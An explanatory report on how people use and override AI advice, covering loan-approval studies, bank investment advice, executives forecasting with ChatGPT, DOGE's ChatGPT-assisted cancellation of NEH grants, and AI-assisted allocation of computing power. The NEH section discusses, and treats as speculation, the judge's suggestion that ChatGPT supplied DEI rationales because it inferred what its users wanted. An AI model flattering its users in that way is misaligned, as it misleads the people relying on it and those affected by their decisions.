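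Profit is also a narrow test of a decision. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a good credit decision as, at minimum, profitable, lawful and unlikely to end in default, and notes that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may matter. A profitable loan could still be unfair to an applicant whom the officer treated differently, and that applicant may be among the missing records.

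### Soft information, personal ties, targets and fatigue

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of loan. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information. Three research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on their labels sorted the rest. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of renovations to his homestead, which were now finished. Another expected a son to help with repayments if necessary. Like the roadworks in the bakery example, these facts change what a number in the file means.

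The table shows how the officer's contribution differed between loans with and without each feature. The last column is in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | 25.3% | +0.4 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| Comment on family support | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
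| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| Application from a remote area | 12.6% | −0.6 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had used | 17.6% | −0.5 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.2 |
| Approval around a holiday | 5.0% | −0.4 |

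Decisions had modestly better results when the officer's comment included soft information, such as details about the borrower's family, but the difference may reflect loan size. An officer who wants to lend more than the AI recommended has more to justify, so he may write a longer comment and include such details. Larger loans also tend to score higher on the profit measure, so his decision to lend more could explain both the comment and the apparent success.

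Personal ties had the opposite effect. An officer from the borrower's home region might know something useful about him, but Chen and colleagues expected the officer to favour him, and the result supports them. They suggest that in remote areas, officers travelled less often to monitor the employees who collect applications, and that those employees sometimes had reasons to make a weak borrower look sound. An officer who trusts such an employee is relying on soft information that is wrong.

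The company created the sales pressure deliberately. A large screen in its meeting room shows how many loans each officer has approved, and officers who had fallen behind their colleagues added less value. Such pressure is a third reason to depart from AI advice, besides having information the model lacks and distrusting the model. An officer who needs another approval may override a refusal that he believes is correct.

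Chen and colleagues interpret two of the rows as algorithm aversion. They reason that officers should defer to the AI when a borrower has several other loans, since software handles complicated cases better, and should not need to see documents it has already processed. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But neither measure records what an officer thought of the AI. The paper's tables list borrowers with other loans under complexity, so the poor results there may only reflect Jansen and colleagues' finding that people do worse on complicated loans. A conscientious officer checking a doubtful recommendation would also ask for the original accounts.

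The last two rows concern mental fatigue. Officers added less value in the two busiest periods of the day, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon, and on working days around national holidays. These effects are smaller than those of ties and targets. Changing work schedules is cheaper, but a bank that wanted better overrides would probably gain more by changing what it rewards.

In July 2024 the company changed its rewards to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous twelve months. In the second half of the year, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before, and hometown ties and remote areas no longer had a statistically significant effect. However, pressure from colleagues and both measures labelled algorithm aversion had more harmful effects than before,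 and fatigue became significant for the first time.

Officers who were held responsible for defaults may have tried harder and used their own knowledge better, but also relied too much on themselves. The comparison covers only two halves of a year and includes no group of officers who stayed under the old rules. At about the same time, the company was also separating the loan department from the department that finds customers, so the new bonus may not fully explain either the good or the bad results.

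### Choosing when to disagree

The Chinese company let officers change anything, and their changes helped about as much as they hurt. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examines what makes a disagreement useful, using a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain differed between the four arrangements.

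ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* says the officers were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. In the interview that follows, Lu explains more specifically that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind a recommendation. Seeing them did not make people disagree with the AI much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more successful.

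The useful cue was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. Suppose the software recommends refusing the bakery a loan and lists ten years of punctual repayments among its main reasons. The officer can see that something is wrong without being a better forecaster than the software. In the experiment, evaluators who noticed this kind of inconsistency were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. Wang and colleagues found that general differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement, but didn't make it more valuable.

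Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. That makes sense, since a person checking accurate software can improve on it only by leaving nearly all of its right answers alone. The successful overrides mostly approved sound applicants the algorithm would have refused, which is the error that matters to the bakery owner, and they did not significantly increase approvals that ended in default.

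Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar field experiment with an Asian microloan company. Evaluators did much better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to reconsider cases and reduced gender bias. The two papers share two authors and vary the same two things, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation. Explanations are little use to evaluators who have nothing to compare them with, and Lu and Zhang add the plausible detail that having both helped evaluators notice connections in the data that they had overlooked.

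A person may also improve on an algorithm without extra information. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, studied human review at LendingClub, the American lender, using applications from 2007 to 2020. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, even when it did not need further review. The study compared these borrowers with others who had identical recorded credit profiles, so differences in interest rates should come from the review.

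Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The increases also helped predict who would later default, even after accounting for the AI's original rate. Because a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from the reviewers' ability to spot risk. They conclude that the increases predicted default mainly because reviewers spotted borrowers whose risk the AI had underestimated.

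The researchers believe that reviewers interpret the same information differently from the algorithm. That is possible, but verification is meant to check facts, and a reviewer who finds that an applicant has overstated his income has learned something new. The researchers also think caution explains some of the increase in rates. A reviewer who worries more about a default than about overcharging a good customer will raise rates even without a particular reason to doubt the applicant.

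LendingClub's reviewers raised interest rates, while the Chinese officers charged less and lent more than their AI proposed. The two groups worked in different markets and under different rules, but both changed loan terms in the direction that their own position would suggest. The Chinese officers, for example, had a reason to collect approvals, which were shown on a public screen. In both companies, the people who checked the AI brought useful judgement as well as their own bias, and an employer who records only the final rate or amount cannot tell how much of each change came from judgement and how much from bias.

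### When a banker passes on the AI's advice

Investment advice often goes through two people, a banker who approves it and a customer who decides whether to act on it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both at a large German savings bank. The bank was considering a product that would let customers invest in other people's personal loans, so the researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73 per cent of the time on loans that were not in its training data.

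Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with an AI's estimate of the risk. They had the final say on whether to recommend each loan, and the researchers paid them for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70 per cent of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

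The bankers therefore departed from the AI in about 30 of every 100 cases, but their accuracy was nearly the same as the AI's. If accuracy fell by 3 points, they were right in about 13 or 14 of those 30 cases and wrong in 16 or 17. Tossing a coin in those cases would have worked about as well. Some of the disagreement may have come from the study's design, because the bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation to invest or stay out.

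Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a banker did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. With 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. There is no sign that the bankers improved the advice, though a bank paying for their time might reasonably expect them to.

The customers responded to the banker anyway. The researchers gave 130 of them 100 euros for each of ten loans and asked whether they wanted to invest it. After a first round of choices, the customers received advice and chose again. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and a second group that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told it came from a banker alone.

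Customers' final choices matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans on which both sources gave the same advice, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time with a banker involved and 68 per cent without. The effect was stronger for riskier loans. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference, which suggests that customers were not impressed by the combination of human and machine skills. A follow-up experiment online suggested that customers followed the banker's advice more because of emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the source, than because they believed the advice was better.

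These customers benefited from following the advice because it was right on seven of the ten loans. But the banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive, not detectably more accurate. If the AI had been wrong on seven loans, and the bankers had caught its errors no more reliably, the same trust would have cost the customers money. A bank that wants customers to accept its AI's advice therefore has a reason to keep a banker in the process even if she never improves a recommendation, and customers can't easily tell whether she does.

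### Executives and the price of Nvidia

Unlike the savings-bank customers, who received finished advice, executives who consult a chatbot have to ask for advice and can keep asking. In an experiment described in *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), they made a first forecast, and the researchers then divided them at random. Some discussed the share in small groups without AI, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast of the price one month ahead.

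People who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

Language models seem prone to this kind of optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the models' forecasts carried recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of possible returns were too narrow. An executive who asked about a rising share could easily come away with a higher forecast and more confidence in it.

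The study still doesn't show much about executives' judgement in general. Everyone forecast the same share, so their errors were closely correlated, and the ChatGPT users would have looked wise if Nvidia had soared that month. Parra-Moyano and colleagues have better evidence about how the two kinds of consultation changed people's minds than about which one produces better forecasts. Colleagues who disagree tend to pull each other towards the middle, but when a chatbot advises one person at a time, no one else is there to object.

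The experiment also did not test the arrangement many firms would choose, in which managers consult the AI first and then debate its answer with colleagues. That discussion might correct the optimism, or everyone might start from the same inflated estimate.

### Dividing capital inside a firm

Dividing a firm's investment budget between its divisions is harder than deciding on one more loan, and there is much less evidence about how well AI helps with it. *Navigating more or less* (Levinthal, 2025), a short essay without data, gives a useful account of where AI might help. It separates decisions about doing more or less of an existing activity (the intensive margin) from decisions about starting a new activity or withdrawing from an old one (the extensive margin).

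A retail chain deciding how much to spend on each of its 200 shops is working on the intensive margin. Software can learn from the chain's years of figures for every shop. Levinthal thinks predictive AI suits this work, partly because people are bad at weighing many measures against each other. He cites 1979 research in which simple formulas beat expert judgement at such trade-offs.

If the chain is considering opening hotels, it has no hotel figures of its own. Generative AI can suggest many possible ventures, but whether one would be profitable depends on what this particular firm can do and on the people who run it. A hotel business may succeed under managers who believe in it when the same plan would fail under managers who were told to carry it out. A forecast made before anyone commits to the plan therefore leaves out part of what determines the result. Levinthal expects a compelling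 leader to inspire that commitment more than an algorithm would, though he doesn't claim that leaders are especially wise.

He also sees a political use for AI advice. Divisions often keep their budgets through power or habit, and an executive who tries to move money may restart an old dispute. An algorithm can recommend the change without having a division to protect. This seems partly right, but somebody chose the measures the algorithm uses, and the divisions supply much of the data. A division head who learns that the model rewards sales growth can bring next year's sales forward. Self-interest may therefore influence the recommendation before it reaches the finance director, who is less likely to notice it at that stage.

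Levinthal cites no experiment in which managers divided a real budget with and without AI advice, so his claims about which decisions suit AI remain untested. The lending studies are a poor substitute because Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans, most of which showed their result within months, while a firm may open one new business in a decade. If its chief executive overrules the AI's advice to stay out of hotels, the result will take years, and the firm will never see what the money would have earned in its shops.

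## Who decided when ChatGPT was used to select US grants for cancellation?

Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. The NEH is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to label many of the grants as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

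Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. The case produced evidence that outsiders rarely see: emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about what happened between the software's answers and the cancellations. Judge Colleen McMahon set out the process in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

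### From staff ratings to cancellation notices

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI or environmental justice "to the maximum extent allowed by law". In a second order, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". In response, NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but the review did not cancel any grants.

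Justin Fox of DOGE had meanwhile started his own review. He searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these labels reflected his subjective views and those of his colleague Nate Cavanaugh. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities research before.

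They first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. That day, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million still unspent, which he wrote could "presumably be clawed back". The next day the NEH sent them the staff ratings, which they used as a starting point. They decided which grants to add by looking at the short description in the spreadsheet, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. They did not read the applications or anything the NEH's staff had written when assessing them.

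For each grant that staff had rated "not applicable", Fox then gave ChatGPT the description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, he did this for 1,162 grants. He did not define DEI for the model, and he acknowledged that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

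Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry pushed American cities to change their building codes, with an explanation that mostly repeated the description and ended in "#DEI". It answered "Yes" for the restoration of the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because this would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It also classified an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome as DEI because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

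Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into a list that marked every grant "Yes" or "No". ACLS says that he gave a "Yes" to every grant that staff had flagged, which would mean that the strength of each rating no longer mattered. He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that an AI had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

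On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was under pressure "from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The next day, McDonald wrote that DOGE should let a grant continue if the rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

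Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April from an email address outside the NEH's system. DOGE staff had drafted them and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. His only part was to let them use his name. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

### Automation bias or a search for reasons?

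Parts of this look like automation bias. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously checked whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with the model. Evidence against the answers was easy to find. Staff who knew the grants had rated them "not applicable", and the grant descriptions were in the same spreadsheet as the answers. This would meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias.

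The choice of grants also suggests that nobody read them closely. McMahon pointed out that many opponents of DEI would welcome a project on Roman law. ChatGPT also flagged a plan to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, whose concerts regularly included patriotic marches. An official picking ideological targets by hand would probably have left both alone.

But a person with automation bias wants the right answer and relies too much on a machine to get it. Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to put "on the road to termination". He used ChatGPT to search for DEI in grants that staff had cleared and, if ACLS is right, accepted every grant that staff had flagged. Someone who wanted an accurate list would have checked both the cleared and the flagged grants for mistakes. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that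 the officials used ChatGPT to help come up with rationales for ending the grants, which is a different task from finding out which grants involved DEI.

The final numbers support this second reading. DOGE cancelled 1,477 grants, and McMahon counted 1,057 of them that it had marked as DEI, which leaves about 420 cancelled without the label. Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the roughly 40 grants that survived must have been unmarked. Every grant with the label was therefore cancelled, as were about 91 per cent of those without it. For most grants, a different answer from ChatGPT would probably have changed only the stated reason for cancellation.

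ChatGPT's answers may have mattered more at the start, and a "No" in mid-March might have protected a grant for a couple of weeks. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who later became acting chairman, testified that he first understood the review to be about DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear that it covered any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

McDonald did what a good second reader should do and told Fox and Cavanaugh that some of the rationales did not justify cancellation. His warning would have given merely careless officials a reason to look again, but these two rejected it. In the terms of the earlier formula, a wrong "Yes" did them almost no harm because it added one more grant to a list that they wanted to be long, so training them to spot AI errors would not have helped much.

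It is less clear who the reasons were for. The notice to grant holders that McMahon quotes said that the NEH was redirecting its funding to further the President's agenda, and that the matter was too urgent for the usual notification. It did not mention DEI. The "DEI Rationale" column went to McDonald, whose name DOGE put on the notices. DOGE did refer to DEI publicly in May, when it announced on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

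"After-the-fact justification" only roughly describes ChatGPT's explanations, which came before the notices but after DOGE had started to treat all unfinished grants from the Biden years as candidates for cancellation. McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate".

For some grants, Fox may have agreed with the model. When lawyers asked him about a documentary on Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, he said that ChatGPT had classified it correctly, because it focused on Jewish culture and on women's voices. He gave a similar answer about a film on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, saying that it focused on a single race. He was defending past decisions, so his answers don't show what he would have decided without ChatGPT, but they make it hard to argue that it led him to decisions he disagreed with.

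Most likely, the wish to cancel grants determined how many were cancelled, and the lack of checking is why so many of the labels were ridiculous.

### Was ChatGPT trying to please its user?

To explain the weak rationales, McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and so had supplied them. This is plausible because language models tend to agree with their users, as described earlier. But it is speculation, whereas her account of what the officials did rests on documents and testimony. None of her legal conclusions depends on this explanation.

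The wording of the question alone could explain most of the answers. "At all" meant that even a weak connection counted, and the model had no definition to apply. Almost any humanities project has some connection with culture, identity or making something available to more people. The 120-character limit also left little room to say that the connection was weak.

ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon saw this as a distinction based on race. The different answers also show that the model's output depended at least partly on the descriptions.

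Her explanation also depends on how Fox submitted the descriptions. If he put hundreds of them into one long conversation, the model could have picked up a pattern in what he wanted. If he started a new conversation for each grant, the model had no earlier requests to learn from, so it could have reacted only to the question itself.

A researcher could test these explanations by resubmitting the same descriptions with a definition of DEI added to the question and the words "at all" removed. If ChatGPT then answered "No" for the Dutch house and the Roman laws, the vague question would be the more likely cause. The researcher could also ask whether each grant related at all to farming. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the Roman laws and the Boston Pops, it would seem to be biased toward answering "Yes" regardless of the subject.

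DOGE could have run a simpler check at the time by reading thirty of the applications. Staff who knew the NEH's work had already rated these grants "not applicable", so every "Yes" disagreed with their rating. Either staff had missed a very large number of DEI projects or the question was too broad, and thirty applications would probably have been enough to tell which.

### An adviser that made the decisions

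Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award the agency's grants. The executive orders assigned DOGE's teams to advise agency heads, and in a separate case the government told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". Formally, then, ChatGPT's output was advice to Fox, who advised McDonald, and only McDonald could end a grant.

McMahon concluded that "DOGE was calling the shots". Fox and Cavanaugh controlled the list, overruled the chairman and sent the notices. McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf". Other NEH officials saw it the same way. The agency's chief information officer told one grant holder that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

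McDonald kept the formal authority, but Fox and Cavanaugh had the effective authority, and ChatGPT had neither. The two officials chose the tool, wrote the question, decided which grants to ask about and cancelled hundreds that never received the label. The arrangement stopped being recommendation-only, because the cancellations no longer required McDonald to act. It worked more like a system that acts unless someone vetoes it, but when McDonald tried to veto some of the cancellations, DOGE went ahead anyway.

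McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, partly because of McDonald's email and partly because McDonald could not explain why particular grants had survived, including one to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia.

McDonald may still have had more influence than her word "powerless" suggests. ACLS says he and Wolfson compiled the spreadsheet of grants to keep, so they probably had some say over the few that survived. Fox's message implied that the cancellations would go ahead without McDonald, but he never tested this by refusing to let DOGE use his name.

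### Why deferring to the expert council was different

NEH chairs had always relied heavily on advice. Wolfson testified that they accepted the recommendations of the National Council on the Humanities more than 90 per cent of the time. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens, whom the President appoints for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. Rates of agreement alone would not show that McDonald was more passive than earlier chairs.

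But those chairs had good reasons to defer. By the time a proposal reached them, a panel of specialists had assessed it, staff had made a recommendation and the council had reviewed it. No chair can be an expert on Roman inscriptions, the plastics industry and Algerian novels. A chair who often overruled the specialists would probably have reversed more good recommendations than bad ones.

The chair also knew how the council reached its advice. By law, he had to wait for that advice on nearly all applications, but he could reject it. McDonald received a list based on descriptions a few sentences long, and his objections changed nothing. He did not know where the reasons had come from, and a reader could easily assume that the column headed "DEI Rationale" was written by someone who had read the file.

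The 90 per cent figure does not prove that the council's advice was good. It is one official's estimate, and the NEH could not see what the rejected projects would have produced. Wolfson attributed the figure to chairs' trust in the peer-review process. That trust was reasonable because people with relevant knowledge had examined each proposal, and the chair could ask them about it. A chair might have similar reason to trust an AI tool if the agency tested it against expert judgements and told the chair how it worked and how often it was wrong.

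### The ruling

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel based on the views it thought they expressed and their association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics in choosing grants. They were also *ultra vires*, or beyond the officials' legal powers, because Congress had never given DOGE authority over NEH grants.

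The government would have faced the same legal problems on these grounds even if ChatGPT had identified DEI projects perfectly. ChatGPT's mistakes made the process look foolish, but its written explanations gave the plaintiffs some of their best evidence of discrimination, even if Fox had wanted them to help defend the cancellations. In hundreds of cases, the explanations showed that ChatGPT had labelled a grant DEI only because it concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group.

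The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, holding that an AI's classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in its official actions. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the ruling an important precedent, although a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

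She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform the grant holders. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds or using the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The order does not require the government to pay anything immediately, although Feldesman describes it as reinstatement. Grant holders who want to enforce payment might have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government.

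The use of ChatGPT became public only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered another search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Until then, the official record contained only material from the NEH, and the notices carried McDonald's name.

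## What does AI advice change in the allocation of computing power?

Different people divide computing power at different levels, so nobody has the kind of power over it that Congress gave one official over the NEH's grants. An engineer sets how much processor time and memory a running program gets. A public programme decides which research projects get time on a shared machine. At an AI company, managers divide the processors among training new models, safety research and serving customers. Automated advice has gone furthest in setting resources for running programs, where software often carries out its own recommendations.

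### Sizing a running program

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs programs across a cluster of machines in units called Pods. For each program, an engineer can set a request (the processor time and memory the cluster reserves) and a limit (the most the program may use). Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes a tool that adjusts both to match actual use.

Engineers tend to request more computing power than their programs need. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), which describes Google's tool for setting resource limits, explains why. A cluster may slow down or kill a program that exceeds its limit, so engineers request extra, and the waste across many machines is massive. The feedback they get probably makes this worse. An engineer whose program crashes finds out within minutes, but if the engineer reserves four times the memory it needs, the only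 sign may be that another team's job waits longer.

A typical recommender records a program's memory and processor use at regular intervals and gives recent records more weight. It then recommends a level that covers most of the weighted use, plus a margin. The software vendor Ryax documents default settings for its recommender that halve the weight of a memory record every 24 hours and of a processor record every 48 hours.

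*Sig-Autoscaling Deep Dive* (Malinowska and Chyłek, 2019) explains that one component of the Kubernetes tool calculates the recommendation, a second selects the Pods to change and a third applies the new figures when a Pod starts. The engineer chooses how much of this to switch on. In "Off" mode, the tool calculates recommendations for the engineer to inspect but changes nothing. Virginia Tech's staff guide, *Vertical Pod Autoscaler*, calls this "Recommendation-Only Mode", and Microsoft's *Vertical Pod Autoscaler* advises newcomers to start with it. "Initial" mode applies the recommendations whenever a Pod is created. "Recreate" mode also shuts down running Pods to change their figures, according to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*.

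In "Off" mode, a program keeps running on the engineer's old figures if he ignores the advice, whereas the bakery's application at the bank waits until somebody signs. A recommendation he studied and rejected therefore leaves the same trace as one he never opened.

Switching back to "Off" doesn't restore the old figures either. Deckhouse's *Vertical Pod Autoscaler* warns that changes the tool has already made stay in place, so the engineer's file may specify 8 gigabytes while the program runs with 2.5. He is back in charge of the setting, but the software's last value remains in use until he notices it.

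### A recommendation from a quiet week

Suppose a university's course-registration program uses 2 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary day and 6 on a registration day. An engineer has set its limit at 8. The last registration day ended a week ago, and the next is on Monday.

With a half-life of 24 hours, everything recorded more than seven days ago carries (1/2)^7 of the total weight, and everything recorded more than eight days ago carries (1/2)^8. The busy day lies between the two, so its share is

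1/128 − 1/256 = 1/256, or about 0.4 per cent

A recommender that covers 90 per cent of the weighted use leaves that day out, and so would one that covers 99 per cent. The recommender calculates that 2 gigabytes is enough, adds a margin of 25 per cent and recommends 2.5. The engineer looks at a chart of seven flat days, sees nothing wrong and lowers the limit. On Monday morning the program passes 2.5 gigabytes and the cluster kills it, then kills it again after the program restarts and the students come back.

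The recommendation was a fair summary of the week it was based on. The engineer could correct it without being better at statistics than the software, because he only needed to remember a date in the university's calendar, which the usage records don't include. Suppose the extra 5.5 gigabytes cost $10 for a fortnight and a failed registration day costs $5,000 in staff time. Keeping the higher limit is then worthwhile if the chance of a busy day in that fortnight is more than one in 500.

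He could also build what he knows into the system ahead of time. Users can set upper and lower bounds on the limits the service chooses, according to a passage from the *Autopilot* paper quoted by Wu (2024) in *Autoscaling according to memory vs CPU*. A minimum of 7 gigabytes would have prevented Monday's failure, even with the software acting alone. But it would also give up most of the saving for the rest of the term, so a minimum only around registration days would be better. Either seems more dependable than relying on him to remember the calendar every time a recommendation appears.

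By 2020, much of this work at Google no longer needed a person's approval. In Autopilot, the system that Rzadca and colleagues described, one piece of software recommended limits and another applied them. Jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48 per cent of the company's resource use. This figure measures how widely Google used the automation, not how often engineers accepted its advice, because the system didn't require their approval.

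A company that uses "Off" mode could measure acceptance by comparing each recommendation with the figure the engineer then set. A 90 per cent match would still be hard to interpret, for the same reason as with loans. Comparing ordinary weeks with the weeks before a known peak would be more informative. Engineers who check the advice should reject more of the recommended cuts before a peak, while those who approve it without checking will accept them at the same rate all year.

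### Time on a shared machine

The US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource give researchers time on computers that few universities could afford. Researchers apply, and each programme chooses which projects to support. An AI system could advise on two parts of that choice, but its advice on one would deserve much more trust than its advice on the other.

AI can advise on how much computing time a project needs and on whether the project is worth doing. If a team asks for 200,000 processor-hours to train a model, software can compare the request with thousands of earlier jobs and suggest that 120,000 would be enough. The programme's staff will learn within weeks whether that estimate was right. A ranking of projects by scientific merit is much harder to test, because the rejected projects produce no results.

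Testing the software on the first part does not show whether its advice on the second is reliable, but people running a programme who find it accurate on the first may be tempted to trust it on both.

### Emergency claims on shared capacity

In an emergency, someone may also have to take computing time from projects that already have it. In March 2020, the White House science office, two federal agencies and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium within a week. Route Fifty (2021) reports that its 43 members shared 600 petaflops of computing power (600 million billion calculations a second) and took on more than 90 projects in a year, modelling the virus and possible drugs. The members did this without contracts or payment.

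Part of the burden fell on the regular users of those machines. According to OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council’s Blueprint*, the White House science office identified side effects that included heavier workloads for staff and delays to other science and engineering projects.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent arrangement that the government could call on in a crisis, and a pilot office is now working on the idea. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says the model was inspired by the Strategic National Stockpile and that its goals include access rules approved in advance and a clear structure for handling requests. Unlike masks, which can sit in a warehouse until people need them, processors lose value while they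 stand idle, so a reserve would probably have to take at least some of its capacity from machines in use.

IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) summarizes a tabletop exercise for the reserve, in which experts discussed two hypothetical disasters. It notes that working out how to allocate computing resources "can be complex".

Suppose a machine has 1,000 nodes, all busy, and a team modelling a flood asks for 300 of them for ten days. Software can work out which jobs to stop with the least waste. A job that saved its progress an hour ago loses an hour of work if it stops now, while one that has run for four days without saving loses four days of work. An operator has little reason to overrule that calculation. But the software might also rank the flood team above a team tracking an outbreak, a judgement that depends on whether either model would change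 what rescuers or doctors do. An operator with ten minutes to decide may accept both recommendations because the one about which jobs to stop is obviously sound.

Rules approved in advance would help. If officials decide which kinds of request take priority before they are under pressure, the operator can let the software choose which jobs to stop. The operator then needs to judge only the requests that the rules don't cover.

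### Dividing an AI company's computing power

The amounts are much larger inside AI companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The company also classified its coding agents' text output by type of work. One category, "Decide", includes decisions about where to allocate resources, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the output.

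The volume of text is a poor measure of influence, though. A recommendation to move a tenth of a cluster from one project to another might take 500 tokens (the word fragments models write in), while the code for the project might take five million. The recommendation would then be 0.01 per cent of the output but could matter more than all the rest. OpenAI's figure shows that its agents write few plans, but not how managers treat the ones they read.

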